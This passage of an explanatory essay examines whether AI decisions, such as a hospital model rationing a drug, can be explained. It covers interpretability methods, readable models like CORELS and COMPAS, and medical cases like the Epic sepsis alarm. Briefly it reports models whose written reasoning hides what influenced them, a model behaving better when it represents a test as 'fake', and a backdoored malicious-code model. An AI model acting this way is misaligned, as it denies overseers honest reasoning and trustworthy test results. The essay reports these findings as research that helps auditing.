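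Outsiders can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because they don't have its weights, but they can use the method on other models with software Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), researchers had already used the software to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small open-weight models. The package, *circuit-tracer*, also lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. For the Gemma graphs it relies on transcoders that Google published, so outside researchers depend on two large companies for the tools as well as the models.

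### Reading words from the middle of a calculation

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, that avoids training a large set of features. It looks for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of how each output of a calculation responds to small changes in each input.

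For each layer, they measure how a small change in activity would affect the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts, which gives one matrix, *J*, for the layer. To read an activity *h*, they calculate

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U norm(*Jh*)).

*W*_U is the model's own table that turns its final activity into token scores, norm puts the numbers on a standard scale, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. The averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt.

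In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens at successive layers. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and when they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

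Over many such exchanges, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The researchers then recorded the model's fuller representation of each concept and separated the part that the lens can read from the rest. Exchanging only the readable part worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for exchanging only the rest, even though the readable part accounted for just 6% to 7% of the representation's variance.

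This is strong evidence that the lens finds activity that controls what the model reports, but weaker evidence that it can explain a medical recommendation. According to Anthropic's own summary, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve this part of its activity. If the hospital's model recommended against a drug because of an association it had learned and applied automatically, the reason might never appear in the lens. The basic lens can also produce only single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

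The lens may be more useful for detecting problems in a model. It showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. An auditor who found such words in a hospital's system would have good reason to keep testing it, even if she couldn't explain any one patient's result.

Sonnet 4.5 is closed, but the method has already spread to published models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, has readouts for some of them, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens needs only a thousand prompts and no second network, so it may prove more practical than autoencoders for very large open models. Calculating *J* for Kimi K3 would still require the hardware to run all of K3.

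### When a simpler method works better

If autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect when a user wants help with something harmful.

Researchers compared two ways of reading the activity of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model. The first, a linear probe, multiplies each unit's activity by a number learned from labelled examples, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of harmful intent. The second probe could use only a few of an autoencoder's features. The researchers expected it to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with so few features should be less likely to pick up misleading coincidences.

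The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 from other sources. They made the set from other sources harder by adding jailbreaks absent from the training prompts and innocent requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on the first two groups and over 0.999 on the third. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher total than a random harmless one. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

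The autoencoders were losing some of the relevant information, since a linear probe trained on activity that an autoencoder had rebuilt also did worse than one trained on the original activity. The team suggests other possible causes, including that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Results from a single task aren't enough to distinguish between these causes, but other researchers have had similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that probes built on autoencoder features don't consistently beat simpler methods in difficult conditions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also mention a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage.

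The linear probe's success shows that the model's activity contains information about harmful intent, but it doesn't explain how the model uses that information. Similarly, a hospital could train a probe to detect when its model represents a patient as elderly, but would still have to find out whether that representation affected the model's advice.

The autoencoders did help the team find a mistake in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful ones. A probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. Pomerleau's steering network made the same kind of error when it learned to follow roadside grass. A tool that finds such errors in medical data would be valuable even if it couldn't explain individual decisions.

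After these results, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, published later the same year, repeats this and says the team released the new tools anyway, hoping other researchers would find them useful.

### Two explanations for one network

A more basic problem would remain even if the tools lost no information. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether researchers' tests can single out one correct explanation. They trained networks small enough that they could list and check every possible explanation.

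One network had two hidden layers of three units each and learned the function XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to calculate XOR is to check whether either input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another is to check separately for "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | First method: A or B | First method: A and B | Second method: A only | Second method: B only | Output |
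|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Méloux and colleagues found that two methods of computing XOR, which give the same outputs through different intermediate steps, could both describe the same network. They tested each method by changing one of its intermediate steps, making the matching change in the network, and checking whether the outputs still agreed. Both methods passed every time, and each matched the network in several different places. When the researchers started from the network instead, they found many different parts of it that could compute XOR alone, and several valid interpretations of any one part.

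This weakens the evidence from experiments like the one on Dallas. The two-step explanation correctly predicted that the model would answer "Sacramento", but a rival explanation might have predicted the same answer. In a lawsuit over the refused drug, experts for the patient and for the hospital could present different accounts of the model's internal steps, both of which passed the accepted tests.

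Nobody has shown how common this is in large models. A language model is far larger than a network that computes XOR with six hidden units, and researchers can't list every possible explanation of a language model to find out. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that correctly predicts a network's behaviour, or lets people control it, may be good enough. An explanation of that kind will often be enough for an engineer fixing a fault.

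Whether the choice between rival explanations matters to the patient depends on what she wants to know. Explanations that reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly must all predict the same result for any change to her record. Any of them would therefore show whether a normal kidney test would have got her the drug, but the hospital could find that out without them by running the model again with a different score. The explanations differ only in how they describe the route from her record to the result. She would need to know that route if she suspected, for example, that the model had inferred her ethnicity from her address and used it against her.

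### Can a model's written reasoning serve as an explanation?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers of open-weight models usually let users read these steps in full, while several closed services show only a summary. The text is easy to obtain and read, so a hospital would be tempted to give it to a patient as the explanation for the model's answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If a model switched to the suggested option with the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning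 mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, mentioned it in 39%.

If a note in the patient's file says that a senior doctor doubts the drug will help her, the model might follow the note and then write three sensible paragraphs about her kidneys. Her lawyer could read every word and still not know that the note had decided the outcome. Running the model again without the note might reveal this, and the lawyer could do that with an open or a closed model, as long as she had the full input.

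Both of these models are now old, but more recent work by Gurnee and colleagues gives further reason for caution. The experiment with 3² − 2 shows that a model can do short calculations without writing them down. In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed that a model was representing its situation as "fake" or "fictional". Removing those patterns could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. A model may therefore behave well partly because it is in a test, whether or not its output shows this.

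A model's written reasoning steps have some use. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to calculate each token, so a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point, and a reader can check whether the steps support the conclusion. If they contain a false statement about a patient, a doctor has a reason to reject the advice. Finding no errors proves much less, because the model may have relied on something it never wrote down.

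### What the training data adds

Published training data makes another kind of investigation possible. OLMoTrace, which Liu, Blanton and colleagues introduced in 2025 for the Allen Institute's Olmo models, finds passages in a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. In a few seconds, it checks every stretch of the output against an index of trillions of tokens, keeps the long and unusual matches, and shows the user the training documents that contain them.

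If a model said a drug was dangerous for anyone with a kidney score below 30, a doctor could use OLMoTrace to see whether that sentence came from a medical journal or an advertisement. Nobody outside Moonshot AI can do this for Kimi K3, because the company has not published the model's training data.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The same sentence may appear on thousands of pages, and the model might have produced it by combining other material, without being trained on any of those pages. The tool also can't find a document that influenced the model but used different words. It is least useful for a recommendation such as "do not treat", which is too short and too common to trace. Researchers would have to retrain the model without a document and compare the results to prove that it affected the output, which is far too expensive to do for every disputed answer.

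### Does explanation depend on openness?

Advocates of open release sometimes argue that outsiders need the weights to explain a model, and research supports this for many experiments on a model's internal activity. But the companies that own closed models already have the weights, and they usually have more computing power and specialised staff than anyone outside.

| Study | Researchers' employer | Model | Can outsiders repeat it on the same model? |
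|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Anthropic | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No |
| Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B | Mostly, though some test prompts came from an internal collection |
| McDougall and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion weights | Yes |
| Méloux and colleagues | French universities and research institutes | Tiny networks they trained themselves | Yes |

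Openness matters most for checking these companies' claims. Lindsey and colleagues were frank about their failure rate, but readers have to trust their figure of a quarter, and a company with a product to sell might be less candid about its next model. Anyone who doubts the negative results on autoencoders can download Gemma 2 and try to do better. A closed company could allow some checking by letting auditors examine its weights in confidence, but the company or a regulator would choose the auditors.

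Size limits what outsiders can do even when the weights are public. The Gemma Scope 2 tools cover models with up to 27 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has about a hundred times as many. Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, which follow features through the whole model. Gemma Scope 2 includes these only for its two smallest models, because the number of weights in the transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers in the model. For larger models, Google provides simpler transcoders. The models that outsiders can study most easily are therefore much weaker than those a hospital would want to use, unless developers can train capable networks to be simpler.

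## Can a system be built so that publishing it does explain its decisions?

Publishing a model can explain its decisions if the model is short enough for a person to read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build readable models whenever a decision can seriously harm someone.

She opposes the usual alternative of building an unreadable model and then explaining it with a simpler one that imitates it. If the two always agreed, nobody would need the original. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell. Even perfect agreement wouldn't be enough, because the simpler model could reach the same outputs from different facts.

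### COMPAS and the Loomis case

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version of COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, such as whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, into scores from 1 to 10. Its owner, Equivant, treats the formula as a trade secret.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS risk scores of over 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* reports its finding that, among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica also fitted a simple model to the scores. Because that model used race, the reporters concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may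 not use race, since age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern. The error rates are unequal in either case, but outsiders can't determine whether COMPAS depends on race without seeing its formula.

COMPAS is opaque for a different reason from Kimi K3. The company that owns COMPAS keeps it secret. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it.

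Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. If a clerk has a 1% chance of getting any one entry wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For a model that needs only three entries, the chance is about 3%.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS score. He argued that he couldn't contest the score's accuracy while the formula was secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that he could check the information that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it forbade judges to let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required a written warning about the tool's limits, including its secrecy. By checking the inputs, Loomis could find out whether the company had his age right,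 but not how much his age had raised his score.

### A model of three rules

Secrecy would be easier to defend if it made predictions more accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave short descriptions of real defendants to 400 people recruited online and asked them who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS.

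Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, searched the Florida data for the best short list of rules. Their method, CORELS, found this one, in which the first rule that fits a defendant decides the prediction:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
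3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose a 22-year-old man with two prior offences comes before a court. The first rule doesn't fit him, but the second does, so the list predicts arrest. That is the whole reason for the prediction, and he can check it without an expert. He can also see that the list would have predicted no arrest if he had been 24 or had only one prior offence.

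CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of past cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth adding. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result each unfinished list could still achieve. If that result is worse than the best complete list so far, the program discards the unfinished list and everything that begins with it. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no better list exists for those past cases and the conditions it was allowed to use. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Florida data.

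The rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, so it is wrong about roughly one defendant in three. Many would also call it unfair that the list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record. The list doesn't mention race, but its errors could fall more heavily on black defendants, because prior offences and age correlate with race. Publication lets a defendant's lawyer raise these objections in court, but a judge or legislature still has to decide whether they are valid. Angelino and colleagues warn against basing policy on such lists, which don't account for how much worse one kind of mistake may be than another.

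Rudin thinks companies have a financial reason to avoid models like this. Equivant can charge courts for COMPAS, but nobody can charge much for three rules that anyone can copy. She considers a law that would forbid unreadable models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public. Such a release would do more to reduce dependence on a supplier than the release of Kimi K3, because a court could apply the rules by hand, without accelerators.

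### How readers caught the asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project rejected them because a simpler model, made up of readable rules, had learned a rule that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

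The rule described a true pattern in the data. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that predicted low risk for them could have led a hospital to send them home without that treatment.

Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't have exposed the danger, since those patients had received intensive care too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how the researchers noticed the odd rule and asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they couldn't tell whether the networks had learned other patterns that needed correcting,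 for example that pregnancy lowered the risk.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. It calculates a risk score by adding separate terms:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

β₀ is a starting value. Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one fact changes the score, and each *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. Age, for instance, lowers the score by about 0.25 for patients under 50 and raises it by about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. The model has 56 terms, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph.

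The new model also learned the asthma pattern, but this time a doctor could easily fix it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the other terms. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause and recommended investigating before anyone removed those terms.

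They compared the model with others on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures below give the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died (or returned) above one who didn't.

| Method | Can a doctor read it? | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
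| Random forests, which combine many decision trees | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, which also combines many small models | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Caruana and colleagues' model | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable model did best on the first task and practically tied for best on the second. Its safety still depends on doctors noticing its errors. The asthma rule was easy to spot because it contradicted what doctors knew, but they might have missed a false pattern that sounded plausible.

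### Networks that decide through named concepts

The facts in these examples came in a form people already understood, such as an age or a test result. An X-ray is millions of points of light and dark, and no short list of rules about individual points could identify a disease. Koh and colleagues proposed concept bottleneck models in 2020 to make part of such a decision readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design as two steps:

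*x* → *c* → *y*.

A network scores the input on concepts that people have named, and a simple formula calculates the output from those scores alone. For example, a network might give a chest X-ray 0.9 for fluid around the lung and 0.2 for a collapsed lung. If the formula multiplies these scores by 2 and 3 and adds the results, the output is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4. A doctor who looks at the image and sees no fluid can change the 0.9 to zero, which reduces the output to 0.6.

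The step from the image to the concepts is still an ordinary neural network, so nobody can tell from reading it why it found fluid. The named values can also carry information beyond what their names describe, a problem called concept leakage. Rudin cites an X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on the images, which identified the type of machine. If a concept model gave slightly higher fluid values to portable X-rays, the type of machine would affect the diagnosis without appearing in the explanation.

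Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs have applied the design to language. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights, and Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced its release in February. They first had to build a library of over 33,000 concepts and use it to label more than a trillion tokens of text. The model passes its internal activity through these concepts just before it chooses a token, and the token's score is the exact sum of the concepts' contributions plus a remainder.

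The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average test scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is weak in absolute terms, with 44.4% on a set of school mathematics problems and 8.5% on a standard programming test. In experiments on smaller models, the concepts made training slightly less efficient, but the loss of efficiency didn't grow with more computation.

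According to Madsen and colleagues, concepts account for about 88% of the model's predictions. This figure includes "unknown" concepts that the model formed itself and nobody has named. Suppose "kidney disease" contributes 1.2 to the score for advising against a drug, "drug safety" contributes 0.6, unnamed concepts contribute 0.9, and the non-concept remainder contributes 0.2. Concepts then account for 93% of the score, but named concepts account for only 62%. The patient also couldn't learn from the 1.2 what kidney score would have changed the advice, though she could from CORELS-style rules.

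A commenter in an online discussion of *Steerling-8B* suspected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable without the concepts affecting what it does. The exact sum addresses part of this worry, because a concept with a large contribution does change the score. But when Madsen and colleagues tried to push the model towards chosen concepts late in its main training run, about a third of the less common ones never became active. Later training improved the results. The named and unnamed concepts also began to overlap late in the main run, a problem the team had not seen in smaller experiments. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that readability improves as models grow. Madsen and colleagues claim only that people can use the model to answer particular questions about its outputs, not that they can understand the whole model.

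### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have also tried to make the inside of a language model readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units, as ordinary networks do in superposition.

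For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed every part of the models that the task didn't need. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit that remained had nine connections. One unit detected that a quotation mark had appeared, another registered whether it was single or double, and an attention layer carried that information to the end of the text. On average, the circuits for the 20 tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

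The researchers tested their understanding of another circuit by predicting how it would fail. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A hospital would want this kind of explanation because it can warn of a mistake before it reaches a patient.

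*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result from circuits to single weights. It reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. If the lower ratio held for a model as capable as Kimi K3, renting the hardware to run it would cost about 70 million dollars a year instead of 700,000. Only the largest companies could then afford to run a readable model, even if its developer gave the weights away.

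### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability must conflict. She makes the claim most firmly for data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as ages and test results. While predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that different methods differed by at most 1% in performance, and that understanding the results helped her team correct the data and improve the predictions. She also argues on theoretical grounds that if the data allow many different models to be almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

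The evidence from COMPAS supports her less than it seems to. People with no training did nearly as well as COMPAS, which suggests that no one can predict reoffending well from these data. A simple model easily matches a complicated one when the data have little predictive value. The pneumonia results are better evidence, but on another dataset from the same 1990s project, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Caruana and colleagues' newer kind of readable model might have closed that gap, but they don't report trying it on that dataset.

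For images, Rudin cites a network she helped develop that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. But the network also learned how to measure resemblance, so a reader can see which heads it matched without knowing why they counted as similar. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of method affects performance more for images and sound than for structured data.

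So far, explaining language models more thoroughly has required making them much less efficient. Steerling-8B gives up a modest amount of performance but leaves most of its computation unexplained. Gao and colleagues can follow every step of a small task, but their method is too inefficient for large models.

A hospital that rations a drug may not have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. If its policy depends on kidney function, age and allergies, it can train a readable model on those facts and measure how much accuracy it loses compared with an unreadable one. If the facts are hard to find in doctors' notes, a language model could extract them, and the readable model could then make the decision. Nobody could say why the language model misread a note, but the patient could see that it had recorded an allergy she doesn't have, and the hospital could correct the entry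 and run the readable model again.

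## Where lives are at stake, is an explanation needed, or proof that the system works?

A hospital may be able to ration a drug with a model that people can understand, but the most capable systems for interpreting scans and driving cars are neural networks that nobody can fully understand. Hospitals and regulators therefore have to decide whether strong evidence that such a system works can replace an explanation of a particular output. The question arises during approval, during supervision, and after the system has harmed someone, and different evidence is useful at each stage.

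### London's argument from lithium

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that critics were holding AI to a standard that medicine doesn't meet. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *"Just" accuracy?*, which disagrees with him, quotes his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". He means that doctors often act on patterns they have noticed, without a theory to explain them, and can't always say how they reached a judgment.

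London thinks explanations deserve trust where people understand the causes, as engineers do with bridges. In medicine, people often don't understand the causes, so a convincing explanation can be false. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the cancer returning, until trials showed that it didn't. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying more often.

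London concludes that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system as they judge a drug, by its measured results on the task they want it for. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If a hospital rejects the more accurate of two systems because nobody can explain it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

Lithium differs from an unreadable model, though, because a psychiatrist can say why she prescribed it even if she can't say how it works. The patient has bipolar disorder, and trials found that lithium helps people who have it. The patient can dispute that reason by showing that the diagnosis is wrong. A doctor who passes on the output of an unreadable model may have no such reason to give. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that this would erode the respectful care that patients are owed, even if the model is reliable. He would allow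 such models only for patients in dire straits, or where a doctor can confirm the result independently, as a writer checks a spellchecker's suggestion. The second condition rules out a system that detects something doctors can't see for themselves.

### What a refused patient could do with a reason

Suppose the model that advised against giving a patient a scarce drug is right 95% of the time. That gives the hospital, which treats thousands of people, good evidence that the model works, but it doesn't help the patient find out whether the model is wrong about her. If she learned that the advice depended on her last kidney test, she could point out that the laboratory had mixed up two samples.

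A reason could also help her doctor notice an unusual case. If she has a transplanted kidney and the reason shows that the model treated her test result like anyone else's, the doctor might realise that the model was trained on few patients like her. If she died after the refusal, the reason would help a court decide whether the laboratory, the doctor who followed the advice, or the company that made the model was at fault.

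London's argument works best where everyone agrees on what a right answer is. A biopsy can show whether a system that reads scans found a cancer. Who should receive the last dose of a drug depends on how the hospital weighs age, need and the chance of benefit, so no later test can show whether the choice was right. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness requires AI to be explainable when hospitals use it to allocate resources, and that argument is hard to answer with a trial.

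*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises a similar problem about decisions to withdraw treatment. Families often dispute these decisions because doctors haven't made clear whether they think the treatment can't work or think another patient needs the resources more. A probability of survival alone doesn't show which reason applies. The article allows that greater accuracy might make up for the loss of transparency. But a more accurate probability won't reassure a family that suspects rationing.

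### X-ray models that learned the wrong thing

London's position depends on tests being able to expose a bad model. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with almost perfect accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated how these networks worked by building a similar one from the same kind of public data. The 112,120 images of people without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, while the 408 images of people with it came from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore do well by recognising where each image came from.

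The network scored about 0.99 on new images from the same sources, on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, where guessing scores 0.5. The researchers then tested it on X-rays from Spain, and trained a second network on the Spanish images and tested it on images from the original sources. On the unfamiliar images, the networks scored only 0.70 to 0.76, losing about half of their advantage over guessing.

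To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the corners of the X-ray, or the small letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Since a saliency map only suggests a cause, they tested the letters directly by replacing the marker on an uninfected patient's X-ray with one from an infected patient's. The network's estimate of the chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

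Testing on images from elsewhere had already revealed a problem, and the explanation tools identified it. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network's shortcut may also work at another hospital. Their networks could tell a patient's sex from an X-ray almost perfectly in both sets of images. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could raise its score by recognising men, and the outside test would not reveal the shortcut. They conclude that developers should have to use explanation tools before a system reaches patients.

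This is the strongest evidence here against relying on test scores alone. But the tools helped investigate the whole system, so it doesn't show that each patient needs an explanation. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2021) that a system may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only when someone looks at many. According to DeGrave, hospitals rarely if ever used these models to treat patients. At least one, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but possibly only for research.

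London discusses a similar problem, in which a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk because hospitals had treated them so intensively. He argues that the model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. Approving systems only for the exact task on which they were tested would prevent this mistake. But someone first has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in that project people noticed because they could read the model's rule.

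### A sepsis alarm that hospitals used before testing it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues published a test of it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

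Epic's sepsis prediction model scored 0.63 when tested, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

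The first version of the model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that people could have read if Epic had published it, so the failure had little to do with neural networks. Much of the difference in scores came from what each side counted as success. Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team removed the alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened, because they added no new information. Singh says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition isn't the one that matters to patients. Epic responded that its customers could see accuracy figures and information about the model's training on its user website, Fierce Healthcare reported.

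Results from a single hospital don't settle the matter. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that outside tests of the first version of the sepsis model gave scores from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that combines many decision trees and that each hospital can tune to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the old version at every site. The harder-to-read version was therefore more accurate, which fits London's argument. But Epic had also corrected earlier problems in how it built the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much less accurate a readable formula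 would have been.

Most of the alerts are still false. Suppose the hospital in Michigan sets its alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Of every 1,000 patients, about 41 develop sepsis, and the alarm catches 25 of them. It also goes off for about 163 of the other 959, or 17%. So 25 of the 188 alerts, or 13%, are correct. At the other three health systems, between 20% and 26% of alerts were correct.

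The alert threshold that catches 60% of cases also varied, from 14 out of 100 at Michigan to between 29 and 37 at the other sites, so a patient with a score of 20 would set off the alarm only at Michigan. These figures exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before blood count results were available, because Epic advises against relying on their scores. Such patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients. Their study couldn't show whether the alerts saved lives, which is the kind of proof London's argument would require.

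### What a large trial of mammography showed

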